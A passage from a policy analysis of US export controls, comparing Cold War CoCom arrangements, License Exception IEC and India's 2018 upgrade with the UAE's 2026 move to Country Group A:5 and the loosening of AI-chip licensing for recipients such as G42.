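Some benefits mattered far more than others. Swiss and Finnish companies could reexport most goods controlled for national security to CoCom countries without seeking US permission. Singapore had one benefit that was nearly obsolete and another that covered only its government agencies. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989. Ireland and Hong Kong later joined the list of cooperating governments.

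Singapore's benefit for government agencies resembles the one the UAE received in 2026. It let American exporters send Singapore's agencies any item controlled for national security without an individual licence. Finland, Sweden and Switzerland also received a version for government-controlled companies, which covered everything except supercomputers. The UAE's terms for companies are almost the reverse, since its state-owned corporations get no automatic access and G42 can receive only AI servers under STA.

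American law, in section 5(k), once required favourable treatment for non-members with comparable controls. In an earlier report, the National Academies supported a wider "community of common controls", which they considered realistic partly because of progress with neutral European countries.

In practice, officials had a lot of discretion over when a country had done enough. The same Act required the president to certify countries, inside or outside CoCom, whose programmes met the law's standards, and most exports to a certified country would then have been free of controls. By 1991 the executive branch had certified none. Other CoCom members were also less keen on the policy. According to the National Academies, some were reluctant to negotiate because they thought the American terms extended US law into other countries.

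### How License Exception IEC works

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools, advanced transistor technology and metal 3D-printing equipment to any country. The relevant regime had not adopted these controls. The same rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) for countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

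BIS decides eligibility item by item. If the technical thresholds in a country's control "substantially align" with the American ones, BIS adds the country to a public table for that item. Exporters can then ship the item to that country without applying for a licence, and companies there can reexport it to other countries listed for the same item.

STA does not cover these items, so a place in Country Group A:5 does not remove the need for a licence. Besides IEC, exporters can use only parts of four other exceptions, for purposes such as replacing faulty components or supplying the US government. Exports to an unlisted country therefore generally need a licence. BIS presumes approval for countries in A:1, the group based on Wassenaar membership, presumes denial for those in D:1 or D:5, and considers the rest case by case. Wassenaar members thus keep an advantage even if they have not adopted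 the new controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, dated 2 December 2024, lists 14 countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom.

| Item | Eligible countries |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers (4A906) | All 14 |
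| Technology for gate-all-around transistors, used in the newest chips (3E905) | All except New Zealand |
| Cryogenic cooling systems for quantum computers (3A904) | Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom |
| Metal 3D-printing equipment (2B910) | Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom |

Suppose an American company had orders for a controlled quantum computer from Slovenia, South Korea and the UAE in December 2024. It could ship to Slovenia under IEC. It needed a licence for South Korea, though BIS would presume approval, and a licence for the UAE, which BIS would consider on its merits. Slovenia qualified for IEC because it had adopted a matching control and was listed in the table of eligible countries, even though it belongs to only three of the four regimes and South Korea belongs to all four.

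Although the UAE moved to Country Group A:5 in July 2026, even an Emirati ministry still cannot receive a controlled quantum computer under License Exception STA.

Licence Exception IEC does not require regime membership, so Taiwan or the UAE could qualify by adopting matching controls. But all 14 countries on the December 2024 table belong to Wassenaar. The exception is therefore good evidence that membership may not be enough, but it doesn't yet show that BIS will trust a non-member based on its controls.

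### Wassenaar's slow lists and the smaller groups

Supporters of IEC value its speed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), Thea Rozman Kendler, then in charge of export administration at the Commerce Department, said the exception built "increased agility" into the system. Wassenaar can add an item only if no member objects, and Russia has blocked some new entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Willing governments can adopt the same control without waiting for the rest.

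The Wassenaar Arrangement's work has slowed but not stopped. Late in 2022, at their first plenary since 2019, members agreed to control supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). They also updated the controls on high-performance computers. Two years later they added suborbital spacecraft and technology for making the metal powders used in 3D printing, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The 2025 statement lists updates, clarifications and removals, but no new controls.

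These statements are the chair's summaries and do not list the proposals that failed. None of the three mentions quantum computers, although by December 2024 the United States and the 14 countries on the IEC table all controlled them. More than a third of Wassenaar's members had therefore adopted similar controls on a technology with clear military uses, without announcing a common entry for it. The deadlock seems to be worst for the newest and most contested technologies, where the United States most wants its partners' help.

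Governments had started to act separately before BIS created IEC. In 2023, Spain began controlling advanced quantum computers and the Netherlands began controlling some chipmaking machines. The United Kingdom and Canada followed with national controls in 2024. Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* reports that the European Commission added new controls on emerging technologies to the EU's list in September 2025. That list binds every EU country, including those missing from the December 2024 table, such as Poland and Sweden. They should be able to qualify for IEC wherever the EU's thresholds match the American ones.

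The law firm Dorsey's *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* (2024) suggested that IEC might signal a turn from the traditional regimes towards "plurilateral" controls (those agreed among a smaller group). But BIS hasn't abandoned the regimes. The Export Control Reform Act requires the United States to seek to have these technologies added to the relevant regime's list, and BIS acknowledged that duty when it created IEC.

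Supporters can also point to how quickly the table grew. Eight foreign countries qualified for at least one item on the first day, and another six qualified within three months. This shows that countries can qualify far faster than they can join a regime. It is only weak evidence that the exception persuaded governments to act, because BIS had already discussed the controls with its partners at length, and several had announced or adopted their own before the exception existed.

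### The UAE's export controls

The UAE has had an export-control law since 2007 and replaced the original with Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021 on goods subject to non-proliferation. The federal Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation issues permits for controlled goods and oversees the country's financial sanctions against terrorism and weapons proliferation. The UAE's control list draws on the lists of the four regimes. On paper, the country has the basic parts of a system that a Wassenaar applicant would have to show.

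A good law is weak evidence of good enforcement, and enforcement matters especially in a trading hub with a history of diversion cases. In July 2026 BIS described the Emirati system in general terms, and CoCom's five elements are useful for judging how much of the case BIS made.

| CoCom's element | What BIS wrote about the UAE | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Import certificates and proof of delivery | The system covers imports | Whether officials confirm that goods arrive |
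| Control over reexports | The system covers exports and transshipment | How many reexports officials refuse |
| Control over the country's own exports | The system covers military, chemical, biological, missile, nuclear and other sensitive items | Whether its thresholds match American ones |
| Cooperation with checks | A US export control officer works with local authorities | How many checks take place and what they find |
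| Cooperation on enforcement | The two governments monitor trade for illicit procurement networks | Prosecutions, seizures and free-trade zones |

BIS addressed most of the elements to some degree but gave no results for any of them. The UAE could be a "regional leader", as BIS wrote, and still have much weaker enforcement than Germany or Japan, whose exporters and customs officers are the more relevant comparison for A:5.

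Elsewhere, the rule's wording is more cautious. The Federal Register notice says BIS acted "in recognition of the UAE's commitment to implementing effective export controls", which describes an intention more than a record. It also says the two governments developed the UAE's protections together because of their close military and commercial ties. Morgan Lewis sees the UAE's removal from D:3 and D:4 as giving practical effect to its status as a Major Defense Partner. If that is right, the UAE's controls may have mattered less to the decision than its relationship with Washington.

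A test based on national controls could also cover AI chips, which the regimes' lists largely omit. The July rule lets approved recipients buy chips without a licence, but it does not require the UAE to adopt its own version of entry 3A090 first. BIS could have set that condition, as IEC does for quantum computers. Emirati customs officers would then have had grounds under their own law to stop a shipment of servers to China.

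### Who decides that controls are equivalent

Under this approach, someone has to decide whether a country's controls are good enough. For IEC, BIS decides. Its published test covers only whether the country has adopted equivalent technical thresholds, not whether it has enough licensing officers, inspects cargo or punishes smugglers.

Congress was more sceptical of control lists during the Cold War. The Export Administration Act sometimes required officials to decide whether another country was effectively keeping certain goods from the Soviet bloc, and it specified that having those goods on a control list was not, by itself, credible evidence of effective control. IEC relies on much the same kind of evidence. This may be reasonable for its current members, which have long-established licensing systems, but it would be riskier for a country whose enforcement BIS knows less well.

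Judging enforcement is difficult even among allies. In 1988 CoCom set up a working group to raise its members' controls to a common standard. The members submitted analyses of their own systems, and in June 1990 they agreed to comply fully by April 1991. The National Academies found it hard to identify specific weaknesses in any member's system, because members insisted that their measures need only be equally effective, not identical, and judgements of effectiveness were subjective. A published standard would not remove that difficulty, but it would let outsiders see which evidence BIS had relied on.

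BIS already publishes criteria for a narrower decision about STA. Before an exporter can use STA for certain military equipment, such as some aircraft and warships, the Commerce, Defense and State departments must agree that the model is eligible. They consider whether the model gives the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and whether it is available elsewhere, according to BIS's *License Exceptions*. The EAR contain no comparable test for deciding which countries belong in A:5, and the July notice neither includes nor cites an assessment of the UAE's export controls.

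BIS may have relied on confidential information from its officer in the UAE, so the lack of a published assessment doesn't show that the country's controls are poor. But it leaves other countries unsure whether they would need a better law, more inspections or a closer defence relationship to get the same terms.

BIS could also require documents from a country's own licensing authorities for each exempt shipment, as it does for Hong Kong. An exporter who uses a licence exception to send most kinds of controlled goods to Hong Kong must first obtain a copy of the local import licence, or an official statement that none is needed. Anyone who reexports such goods from Hong Kong under an exception needs the equivalent export document. Local officials can therefore stop a suspicious shipment, and American investigators can later check it against their records. In the July rule, BIS did not require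 Emirati permits in this way.

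## The case for exceptions as part of a strategic partnership

Supporters of the UAE's new status often treat licence exceptions as a tool of alliance policy. On this view, the United States should make trade easiest with countries whose strength serves American interests. Regime membership and good export controls count in a country's favour, but so do military cooperation, investment and the chance that it would otherwise buy from China.

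Supporters also object when export rules are inconsistent with security ties. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the UAE's old classification sent a "mixed signal" because US rules treated a close security partner "like a serious diversion risk".

### Military cooperation, trade and investment

The United States bases about 3,500 personnel at Al Dhafra Air Base in the UAE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). It also sold the country more than $33.8 billion in arms through its government-to-government programme between 1950 and 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the July rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), first cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, and later mentions its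 commitment to preventing diversion.

Most of the military benefit is in routine supply. Kristian Alexander, a UAE-based analyst, expects faster purchases and easier maintenance as components, software and technical data move more freely, according to Breaking Defense's *'Easier access'*. The upgrade does not affect the UAE's stalled purchase of F-35 fighters or its bid for MQ-9 drones, because the State Department controls those under separate rules.

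Albert Vidal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the same outlet that the change might help a drone-making joint venture between the American company Anduril and the Emirati defence group EDGE. But EDGE cannot receive goods under STA because it is not on the list of approved recipients. It benefits instead from the UAE's removal from Country Group D:4, which lifted restrictions on supplying Emirati drone programmes.

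The Emirati government puts more weight on trade. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, called the UAE one of the "most steadfast US allies" and pointed to an American trade surplus of $23.8 billion with it. UAE Perspectives' *Ambassador Al Otaiba on the UAE's Landmark US Export Control Upgrade* (2026) puts total trade at a record $39 billion in 2025 and credits Emirati purchases with supporting nearly 206,000 American jobs. It also describes the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East for 17 years running, and BIS made a similar claim in the July rule. The Congressional Research Service ranks the UAE second in 2024, behind Israel, but first as a market for American exports. The error does little harm to the commercial argument, because licence exceptions make exporting easier.

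Investment is a weaker reason for an exception. BIS says the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. That may be a good bargain, but it gives little assurance that a thermal camera sold to an Emirati ministry will stay there. A supporter could answer that a country with large investments in the United States has more to lose by letting American technology leak. G42's head of global affairs, Talal Al Kaissi, made a similar point about his company, telling the Aspen Security Forum that it saw strong guardrails on AI computing as a competitive advantage.

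The exceptions also help American companies abroad. More than 1,500 of them use the UAE as a hub, according to US Commerce Department figures. Microsoft plans to invest over $15 billion there by 2029 and needs chips for its data centres. BIS has more power over Microsoft than over a foreign buyer, because Microsoft is based in the United States and does much of its business there. However, Microsoft was already getting chips under the old system. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed it to ship the equivalent of more than 80,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE. For such a company, the July rule mainly offers speed and certainty.

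### Competing with Chinese suppliers

Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the policy was "undoubtedly" meant to make American companies more competitive in the UAE and keep China from becoming its preferred supplier of AI technology. He added that it was not yet clear whether this would work.

The UAE has other options. China is its largest trading partner, according to Chinese government figures, and the two countries' air forces have trained together since 2023. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said in 2022 that his country had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers". Supporters of the upgrade can cite this as a reason to compete harder for Emirati business, and opponents as a reason to check each sale.

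The case for an exception depends largely on what the buyer would do without it. If a Chinese company can deliver a comparable product next month, an American seller waiting for a slow licence may lose the sale and years of maintenance work. The exception does less to keep China out when nobody else makes anything as good, because the buyer will probably wait for the licence.

### India's move to A:5 in 2018

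The nearest precedent is India, which BIS moved from A:6 to A:5 in August 2018. By then the United States had been loosening its controls on India for several years. It had removed Indian defence and space organisations from the Entity List, and in January 2015 it stopped requiring licences for some items controlled for reasons of crime control and regional stability, though exporters still had to file electronic records of those sales. In June 2016 the two governments announced that the United States recognised India as a Major Defense Partner. By January 2018 India had also joined three of the four regimes, each time with American support.

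Wilbur Ross, then Secretary of Commerce, announced the upgrade at a business forum in Washington on 30 July. The rule took effect four days later and made India the 37th country in A:5, as the Federal Register (2018) records. BIS made two main changes:

- It added India to A:1, the group based on Wassenaar membership, and removed the licence requirement for items controlled only under national security column 2.
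- It moved India from A:6 to A:5, which opened STA to many more items, including high-performance thermal cameras.

BIS also ended the electronic filing requirement it had introduced in 2015. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2018) estimated that most items on the Commerce Control List would now qualify for STA when exported to India.

The U.S. Department of Commerce calculated in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross Announces Programs* (2018) that about $9.7 billion of licensed exports over the previous seven years might have qualified, or roughly $1.4 billion a year. Ross said India's new status reflected its membership of three regimes and the development of its national export controls.

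There were strategic and commercial reasons too. Castelino (2018), in *U.S. Elevates India's Defense Trade Status*, wrote that the change could help the United States respond to China's military expansion, reduce Russia's arms sales and give American manufacturers a better chance in the Indian market. Benjamin Schwartz said that around 70 per cent of India's military equipment was of Russian origin and much of it needed replacing, which he saw as an opportunity for American companies to work with Indian manufacturers.

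Critics agreed that the decision was strategic and objected to it for that reason. According to Dawn, the Strategic Vision Institute, a Pakistani think tank, said the United States had changed its non-proliferation policy to suit geopolitical goals such as containing China. The same objection applies to any exception justified by strategic value, because the United States may scrutinize a country's controls less the more it needs that country's help.

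### What the title of Major Defense Partner does

India and the UAE are the only countries that the United States has named Major Defense Partners. The title has a basis in American law, but it does not by itself give a country any licence exception.

Congress recognised India's status in section 1292 of the defence authorisation act for 2017. *Section 1292 of the National Defense Authorization Act of 2017* (Shukla, 2016) says the Secretaries of Defense and State were asked to make it easier to transfer advanced technology, agree with India on ways to verify security and monitor its use of American equipment, and appoint an official to resolve obstacles to defence cooperation. NDTV reported that they were also to assess whether export-control rules needed changing in light of India's status, but section 1292 did not change the rules itself. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Trade Authorization*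 (2018), India had the same access to defence technology as treaty allies only "in theory" until BIS acted in 2018.

Congress went further in the Asia Reassurance Initiative Act, which became law that December as *Public Law 115–409* (U.S. Congress, 2018). It found that the designation facilitates "license-free access to a wide range of dual-use technologies", after taking national security concerns into account. This finding is the best legal support for linking the designation to export controls, but it states Congress's view and does not require BIS to grant an exception. Congress also called the designation "unique to India", so it wasn't endorsing the same access for later partners.

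The title also does not speed up major arms sales, which come under a different law. In 2019 three senators proposed a statement that Congress should consider giving India a faster review (Congressional Record, 2019). Bills in the 2023–24 Congress would have improved India's eligibility for arms sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-U.S.: Major Arms Transfers and Military Exercises* (2026), lawmakers might still wish to consider changing the rules.

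The legal meaning of "Major Defense Partner" is even less clear for the UAE. President Biden gave the country that status in September 2024, and Borter and Shalal reported in *Biden designates UAE as a second major defense partner after India* that the designation allowed for joint training, exercises and other military cooperation. In 2025 the two governments signed a letter of intent to develop the partnership further, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. Congress had told the executive branch to write a common definition of India's status, but the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether officials use that definition for the UAE. The UAE also has no mutual defence treaty with the United States.

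India waited nearly 26 months for better export terms after receiving the title, and the UAE waited more than 21. BIS kept the UAE on two lists of destinations of concern throughout that time. BIS can cite partner status as a reason for an upgrade, but it has to make the upgrade separately.

### India and the UAE compared

| | India, August 2018 | UAE, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes joined | Three | None |
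| Earlier status | A:6 | B, D:3 and D:4 |
| Major Defense Partner | Since June 2016, with recognition in an act of Congress | Since September 2024, by presidential designation |
| Main reasons the US government gave | Regime membership, defence partnership, national export controls, high-technology trade | Defence partnership, trade and investment, commitment to export controls |
| Who can receive goods under STA | Any buyer that meets the ordinary conditions | Approved recipients only |
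| Sales of Sensitive List items under STA | No special report to the US government | Exporter must report them |
| Future regime membership | BIS wanted to help India join the fourth regime | BIS did not mention it |

India entered A:5 as a member of three of the four regimes, which was already the minimum among countries in the group. Its case therefore shows that a country did not need to belong to all four, but not that it could enter without belonging to any.

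BIS also gave membership as a reason. In estimating the rule's effect on paperwork, it wrote that India was in favoured country groups because three regimes had admitted it and it was a Major Defense Partner. The UAE shares only the second qualification. The timing also suggests that membership mattered, because BIS left India in A:6 for two years after it became a Major Defense Partner and moved it up less than seven months after it joined its third regime. But a new administration had taken office in the meantime, and its interest in selling arms to India may have mattered as much as the third admission.

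The two decisions also had different aims. BIS described India's upgrade as one of several agreed reforms that would "ultimately facilitate India's full membership" of the four regimes. India got better terms while moving towards full membership, and Washington could present the exception as support for the regimes. BIS set no such goal for the UAE. It could have promised to back Emirati applications, or made some of the benefits depend on progress towards joining.

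Supporters of the UAE's upgrade can argue, without relying on the precedent of India, that the country has earned its status by hosting thousands of American troops and helping in a war against Iran. That position is coherent, but it requires BIS to accept military cooperation in place of regime membership, which BIS did not do for India.

### Whether approving recipients makes up for membership

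The best reply to the comparison with India is that the UAE received less. India's access to STA covers its whole economy, which Indian officials have to police, whereas BIS limited the UAE's access to recipients it had chosen. BIS had less outside evidence about the UAE's controls, so it was reasonable to trust particular recipients instead of the whole country.

This reply works fairly well for STA, but it doesn't cover the UAE's removal from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which also benefits companies that BIS has never examined. The reply is also weaker for government agencies, because BIS approved them as a group.

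When the recipient is a government, the greater risk is that it will use the goods in ways Washington opposes, not that smugglers will get them. The Congressional Research Service says that press reports and United Nations sanctions monitors have implicated the UAE in backing the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan that the State Department has accused of genocide. The UAE denies backing the group. The reports cited by the Service include ones about Chinese and European weapons, so they are not evidence that the UAE diverted American goods. But they show why a list of approved recipients offers limited protection when the recipient is the government itself. Emirati customs officers are unlikely to stop a shipment that their own government has ordered, and Washington would have to penalise the partner it had just rewarded in order to enforce its rules.

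## The case for keeping individual licences

Some supporters of individual licences would require them for exports of the most powerful AI chips and sensitive military items to any country outside the closest US alliances, whether or not that country belongs to a regime. A country can have good export controls and still be home to a company that would rent its chips to a supplier of the Chinese military. They therefore want American officials to look at the buyer and the order before the goods leave.

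Taken literally, limiting licence exceptions to the closest allies would bring back licences for AI chips going to India, which belongs to three regimes and is in Country Group A:5 but has no defence treaty with the United States. Someone would also have to decide which alliances count as the closest, and that could be as political as choosing the members of A:5.

### What a licence adds

BIS has nine days to review an application and can then refer it to the Defense, Energy and State departments, which have 30 days to respond, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Each department makes its own recommendation. If they disagree, the application goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee. BIS is supposed to settle the case or send it to the president within 90 days, not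 counting the time an applicant spends answering questions.

Suppose an American company wants to sell 20,000 AI chips to an Emirati data-centre operator. The Defense Department might accept the sale only if the operator agrees not to serve certain Chinese customers, and the Energy Department might want a smaller first shipment. If BIS writes both conditions into the licence, breaking either one violates US law, and the operator knows that its next order depends on how it handles this one. Under the July rule, the exporter can ship to an approved recipient after making its own checks.

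The process has been less thorough in practice. In a June 2025 audit, GAO found that the other departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about a buyer. Their officials sometimes recommended refusing an application just to get more information through the dispute process. The Defense Department also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting it. BIS replied that in five of these it had dropped only conditions that repeated the exporter's assurances or did not apply to the sale, and that it did impose conditions in the other two. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before changing conditions.

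### The chip licences for the UAE

A preliminary agreement in May 2025 was meant to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Officials then held up the sales because they feared China could access the technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Middle East Eye. The first licences came that autumn.

| Buyer | Date | Quantity | Conditions made public |
|---|---|---|---|
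| Microsoft | September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips | "Updated and stringent" safeguards |
| American customers, including Oracle | By October 2025 | Several billion dollars' worth | None |
| G42 | November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |

Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported more than 60,000 chips, but Microsoft was counting in units of the A100, a model from 2020. It was shipping GB300s, which are many times as powerful, so the number of chips was much smaller. Microsoft's figure comes from The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. Some totals exceed 80,000 because they include chips Microsoft already had in the country.

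The second row comes from Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) and may overlap with Microsoft's licences. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the G42 approval on 19 November. Humain, a Saudi AI company, received permission for the same quantity as G42.

G42's licence shows that limits on quantity can matter. The company had asked for 100,000 chips a year, according to Leber and colleagues, and only a first batch of the 35,000 its licence allowed had arrived before July 2026. Since then G42 has been able to buy as many chips as its suppliers will sell.

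The security conditions are harder to assess because the government did not publish them. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the approvals while BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements. Leber and colleagues say that the licences limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE and that the July rule removed those limits. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access closes only part of that gap, because it requires a licence only for access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power by companies based in Macau or a D:5 country.

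Licensing also had support among Republicans. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's head in Trump's first term, said the confidential, case-by-case licence requirements in the Emirati and Saudi deals "threaded the needle", according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A few months later, BIS dropped those requirements for approved recipients in the UAE.

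### What remains without a licence

A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies such as G42. This is largely true of individual orders, but officials can still argue about who belongs on the list of approved recipients, and will have occasion to before G42's approval expires in April 2027.

The safeguards that remain are weaker for chips than for goods shipped under STA.

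| Safeguard | AI chips for approved recipients | Goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| BIS must have approved the recipient and every end user | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on dangerous end uses and named end users | Yes | Yes |
| Signed statement from the buyer | No | Yes |
| Record-keeping | Yes, under the general rules | Yes, including the buyer's statements |
| Export filings | No special requirement | Yes, as for a licensed shipment |
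| Checks by the BIS officer in the UAE | Possible | Possible |
| BIS can amend the list of recipients | Yes | Yes |
| BIS can suspend the licence exception without notice | Does not apply | Yes |

In the Federal Register notice, BIS confirmed that exporters using STA must file the same details in the government's electronic export system as for a licensed shipment. It gave no such instruction for licence-free chips. Exporters generally have to file for any valuable shipment leaving the United States, so most large orders from American warehouses should still leave a record. But that requirement doesn't cover servers shipped straight from an Asian factory to Abu Dhabi. If those servers needed a licence, BIS would at least know how many it had approved.

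The rules on named end users are only useful if BIS keeps its lists up to date. In a letter of 29 July 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. The letter is inconsistent, since one of its questions refers to four additions in 2026, but either number would be very low. An exporter checking a new Chinese front company against the list might find nothing, whereas an official reviewing a licence application could also consult intelligence reports.

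BIS can stop later shipments to a company by removing it from the list of approved recipients, but the chips already in its data centre stay there.

The July rule covers only items that BIS controls. Military goods remain under a separate licensing system, and Greenberg Traurig notes that many space-related products still need State Department approval.

### Whether BIS can review licences well

The value of individual licences depends on the agency that reviews the applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, taking 38 days on average.

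The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown between those two years, which critics of the Trump administration often compare, came before Trump returned to office. BIS points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown held up work in 2025. However, the average covers only applications that BIS finished processing, so any that sat untouched for a year would not have raised it.

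Licensing was short of staff long before the recent departures from BIS. GAO found that the part of BIS that handles licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. A Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics reported that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent of its staff, since 2024, and that at least 15 licensing officers had left.

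Several people told Bloomberg that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors had rarely done. A White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" such decisions were over. Another person familiar with BIS's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog and said BIS had processed fewer licences partly because applications had fallen by 15 per cent.

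BIS seldom visits a buyer before approving a sale. In the 2025 fiscal year it carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before licensing, about one for every 560 applications, and the rest took place after shipment. Supporters of the July rule can fairly argue that it removes little on-site inspection, since BIS can still visit an approved recipient after the chips arrive. The rule mainly removes the review of documents and intelligence, and the chance to set conditions.

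Checking sales afterwards also has a staffing problem. On 14 July, the day the UAE rule appeared in the Federal Register, BIS head Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement was "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than his staff could handle. He asked for money to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. BIS was therefore moving some of the most sensitive sales from advance review to later enforcement by a unit that, by his account, already had too few staff.

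### Delay, cost and lost sales

The main argument against licensing is that American companies lose business when decisions are slow. In the CSIS survey, 56 per cent of respondents said their licences took more than 180 days on average, and 54 per cent said they had lost business because of delays. Most knew of foreign competitors with comparable products, and those who knew the licensing times in allied countries generally put them at 60 days or less.

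Trade associations with an interest in the result distributed the survey, which drew only 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies. Companies with bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer. China was a major market for most respondents, and the survey could not separate delays on sales to China from delays on sales to allies. It is decent evidence that some exporters face very long waits, but a poor guide to how long a licence for the UAE would take.

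The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found similar frustration among the council's members. Some had applications pending for one to two years, and 56 per cent said comparable licences used to take one to three months. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Transport Topics. That is twice the 2023 average for all licences, though within the legal limit.

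Supporters of licensing can reply that more reviewers and firm deadlines would fix slow reviews. CSIS recommends both and accepts that sensitive sales need a rigorous review by several departments. The July rule also does little for the backlog, since BIS expects it to eliminate only about 50 applications a year, or about one in 600 of the total. Even if chip licences add somewhat to that number, reviewing a few very large orders for the UAE would not take much of the agency's time.

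The delay matters more to the buyer. A company building a data centre has to order power equipment and cooling systems long before the chips arrive, and it loses money if the building stands empty. A licence covering several years of deliveries, with conditions that BIS checks during that period, would reduce that risk while keeping the review.

### Senator Warren's objections

Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS. In a letter of 5 August (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what security analysis his department had done before the upgrade, and whether the Defense, Energy and State departments had taken part or raised concerns. She cited press reports that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that the technology could reach China. She also cited a report that US intelligence had intercepted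 communications about a Chinese plan to use G42 to steal American technology.

Warren's letter overstates some points. She wrote that past administrations had reserved Country Group A for regime members, but Israel, Singapore, Taiwan and Albania have long been in A:6. She also described STA as working without end-use documentation, which overlooks the buyer's signed statement. Her questions about the other departments are stronger, because the July rule doesn't require the Defense or Energy departments to review applications to join the list.

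#### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Warren's most serious allegation concerns an investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. According to a Democratic staff report from the Senate Banking Committee, investors linked to the UAE agreed to pay half a billion dollars for nearly half of the company four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In a letter, two House Democrats identified the buyer of the 49 per cent stake as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42 (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The public learned of the purchase only a year later, when the Wall Street Journal reported it.

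MGX, the investment company whose applications BIS has promised to review favourably, is a second link. It used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren called the July decision a "corrupt deal" and said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the sale of the stake.

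The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a response that Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" and that there are no conflicts of interest. Kessler testified in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. According to the House Democrats, he did not answer when they asked whether Lutnick had done so. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters about the rule, but it publicly attributed the upgrade to the UAE's defence partnership and its support in the war against Iran.

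The upgrade came a few months after the war began, so its timing is consistent with both the official explanation and Warren's suspicion. ChinaTechNews notes that nothing in the rule shows that the financial dealings influenced it. But a trust run by the president's children does not fully resolve the concern, because he could still know which decisions would benefit his family.

Requiring individual licences would not have removed the suspicion, since G42 received its chip licence in November 2025, ten months after the investment. But it would have given officials in other departments a formal chance to object to later orders, and investigators could have asked for the record. The two House Democrats requested such records for the country upgrade, including any dissent. Earlier, in September 2025, Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin had asked the State Department's watchdog to investigate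 two Trump advisers over UAE chip sales, but its reply did not commit to an investigation, according to Middle East Eye.

### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would tighten chip controls, but not all would restore licences for the UAE. A Senate resolution from February 2026 calls on Trump to reverse his decision to allow chip exports to the UAE. The Lobby News' *A resolution condemning and calling for the reversal of President Trump's decision* (2026) lists no recorded vote, and such a resolution would not bind BIS even if the Senate passed it.

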